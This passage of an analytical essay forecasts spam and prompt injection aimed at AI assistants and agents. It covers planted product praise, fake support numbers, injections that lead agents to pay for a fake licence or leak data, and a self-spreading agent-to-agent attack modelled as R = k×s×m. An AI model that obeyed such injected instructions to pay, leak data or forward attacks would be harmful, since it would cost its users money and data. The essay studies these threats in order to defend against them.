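The history of email spam supports a calmer forecast. Almost half of all email is still spam, but filters and sender checks keep nearly all of it out of sight, and most people don't think of their inbox as dangerous. The evidence on prompt injections is also mostly reassuring. They appeared on about one host in 87,000 in the Common Crawl sample, most were crude, and the better models in the GitHub tests obeyed none of the 43 attacks. If a few large operators keep learning from each attack, spam aimed at agents might be contained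 about as well as email spam is.

This argument is stronger for advertising than for theft. A filter that stops 99% of advertisements leaves the user with a few to ignore. Willison argues that in security a filter catching 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless", because an attacker needs only one success to steal private data. Suppose an attacker sends 100 different versions of an attack and each has an independent 1% chance of getting past the filter. The chance that at least one gets through is

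$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

The attacker still needs the model to obey, but an agent with access to a mailbox can lose everything in it at once.

Low prevalence is also a weak guide to the future. The Common Crawl snapshot dates from October 2025, when few people had an agent that could spend money, so there was little to gain from attacking one. The first recorded spam email was sent in 1978, but no one could have predicted from a count of spam in 1988 that it would make up about 65% of email by 2004. Even Google's security team does not expect a final fix. Gavish writes that injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

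Each forecast may be right about only some kinds of spam, because the economics of advertising, fraud and theft differ. The four developments below could happen together.

### Mostly advertising

Most spam aimed at assistants might stay commercial, with companies planting praise for their own products. This possibility has the most evidence. Companies openly sell paid mentions, and 31 real businesses put promotional requests into links that open an assistant. Khodayari and colleagues found more than 100 times as many promotional injections as attempts to steal information in their collection.

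This kind of spam can continue as long as shoppers keep asking assistants what to buy and planted praise costs less than an advertisement that brings the same sales. Rivals would then copy each other, and each seller would gain less while the answers got worse for everyone, as in the experiments on Bing. Sellers might stop buying planted posts if they could see that the posts brought no sales. That may take a long time, because a seller who finds its brand in an answer can't easily tell how many people acted on it.

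The search defence most likely to transfer to AI assistants is Google's later practice of ignoring most spam links instead of punishing the sites they point to. An assistant could similarly ignore praise from accounts with no history, or from several pages that seem to share an owner. But nobody has yet shown how to reliably identify planted praise when the wording is ordinary and the account is old.

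### Organised fraud

Fraudsters might instead regularly use assistants to find victims. They have already planted false customer-service numbers for 374 brands and put copies of real shops into ChatGPT's recommendations. These frauds rely on a person to call the number or buy from the shop, so they work even if the assistant ignores every injected instruction.

Spam aimed at agents will probably grow if people come to rely on assistants for phone numbers and support pages, and if the companies that run assistants keep declining responsibility for false answers. The income from one victim can be large compared with the cost of planting posts. The $4,500 charge to Marcia Hannon's card, which American Express flagged, would have paid for about 320 packages of planted posts.

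Pharmacies advertised through email spam were vulnerable because they relied on banks to process payments, and fraudsters who get assistants to give out fake company phone numbers may have the same weakness. A fraudster who charges cards needs a merchant account, and an investigator can find out which bank provides it by calling the number and making a test payment, as brand owners did with counterfeit goods. The airlines and banks that the fraudsters impersonate have the motive and the money to do this. But the method fails against anyone who asks for cryptocurrency, or who collects card numbers and uses them elsewhere. Assistants could prevent many of these calls more simply by giving a company's phone number only when it appears on the company's own site.

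### Attacks on accounts and payments

An attacker who can direct an agent doesn't have to persuade a human, so this kind of spam could earn the most each time it is read. Researchers have shown that it can work, with four of 26 models paying for the fake licence in a simulation. Outsiders have tried it too, and were behind at least 29 of the 43 GitHub attacks. So far, nobody has confirmed a loss from an agent that paid or leaked data on its own.

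How spam aimed at agents develops depends on how many people let agents use their accounts without approving each step. For now, the user confirms every payment that a dot makes. If developers relaxed that rule because people found it tiresome, attackers would no longer have to allow for the user refusing a payment. Attackers would also need a reliable way to make money from a successful attack, and stolen data is harder to sell than a software licence.

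The closest precedent is the ILOVEYOU worm of May 2000, an email attachment that, once opened, mailed itself to everyone in the victim's Outlook address book. Microsoft responded with an update that stopped Outlook from opening certain types of attachment and made it ask the user before another program could read the address book or send mail. Limits on what an agent may do work in the same way. They don't depend on judging whether a message is honest, so they hold even when a deceptive message has influenced the model. The update made Outlook less convenient to use, and limits on agents would make agents less convenient too.

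### Agents that spam other agents

If many people have agents, spammers' agents can write to them directly. Mediasat reports that each dot will soon have its own email address. Researchers have seen parts of this in simulations. In Microsoft's mock marketplace, businesses' agents won customers mainly by answering first. In 2023, a mock assistant forwarded an attack to its user's contacts. The nearest cases outside the laboratory are requests on GitHub for other people's agents to star projects or add a promotional header to their files.

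Two different things could happen. Sellers' agents could flood buyers' agents with offers, and each offer would cost the recipient something, because its model has to read it. Or an injected message could spread by itself. Suppose a hijacked agent writes to $k$ contacts, a share $s$ of them have an agent that reads mail and can send it without approval, and each of those obeys with probability $m$. On average, each hijacked agent then hijacks

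$$R = k \times s \times m$$

others. The message spreads if $R$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below.

If a hijacked agent messages 100 contacts and half of them have such an agent, a compliance rate of 8% gives an $R$ of 4, so each round hijacks four times as many agents as the last. At 0.2%, $R$ is 0.1 and the attack dies out almost immediately. If only a tenth of the contacts have such an agent, even 8% gives an $R$ of only 0.8. An advertiser can make up for low compliance by sending more messages, but a message that spreads by itself dies out when $R$ is below 1, except for the copies the attacker keeps sending by hand. This scenario therefore requires both widespread agents and fairly poor models, and it currently looks like the least likely of the four.

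Sender authentication is the email defence most likely to help here. If every message between agents carried proof of whose agent sent it, a receiving agent could refuse strangers or limit how much they send, and a provider could suspend an account that suddenly wrote to hundreds of people. Requiring a computation or payment for each message would deter bulk offers but probably not people who hijack agents. Laurie and Clayton objected that spammers would solve email puzzles on other people's computers, and similarly, someone who hijacks an agent would be spending its owner's money.

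### What to watch

Four kinds of measurement would help to show which course is developing.

| Course | What growth would look like | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly advertising | Repeated scans find more promotional text, and planted posts keep selling | Promotional injections on 139 of 2,042 hosts; 13 posts for $14 |
| Organised fraud | Victims report losses after calling a number or visiting a shop that an assistant gave them | False numbers for 374 brands; total losses unknown |
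| Attacks on accounts and payments | Banks record payments that an agent made on a stranger's instructions | No confirmed loss |
| Agents spamming agents | The same text arrives from the accounts of many unrelated users | None found outside simulations, apart from requests on GitHub |

Repeated web scans are useful only if they use the same archive, phrases and counting method. Small changes between scans may be due to chance. The Common Crawl sample contained 285 hosts with an injection, and two scans could easily differ by almost 50 hosts even if the true rate stayed the same. The full collection had only ten hosts with instructions to steal information, so even a rise to 18 could be chance. Shared templates make the counts noisier, because one popular plugin could add hundreds of hosts in a month. Scans for phrases also miss planted claims. Researchers could track those by asking the same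 assistants the same shopping questions every month and checking who published the pages behind each recommendation.

The relevant compliance rate is how often an adaptive attacker can get an agent with a payment or email tool to comply. Developers now publish success rates after repeated attempts, but each uses its own tests. Running a shared test on each new model would show whether compliance is falling faster than the number of readings is rising. If compliance fell 40-fold while readings rose threefold, attackers would earn about a thirteenth as much, unless each success became more valuable.

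The prices attackers charge can unintentionally reveal how well their methods work. A low price for planted posts shows that they are cheap to make but is little evidence of whether they work. If sellers of attack kits began to charge for each recommendation or hijacked account, that would be stronger evidence, because sellers who are paid by results must expect to get them. Email spammers were being paid this way by 2008, when pharmacies gave them a commission on each sale.

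Recorded losses would be the most direct evidence, but they are the hardest to collect. Banks and police would have to note whether a person or an agent made the payment, and what the agent had read beforehand. Signed payment mandates could show who made the payment. Finding out what the agent had read depends on developers keeping a record of the pages and messages behind each purchase, and on the user noticing that something went wrong.
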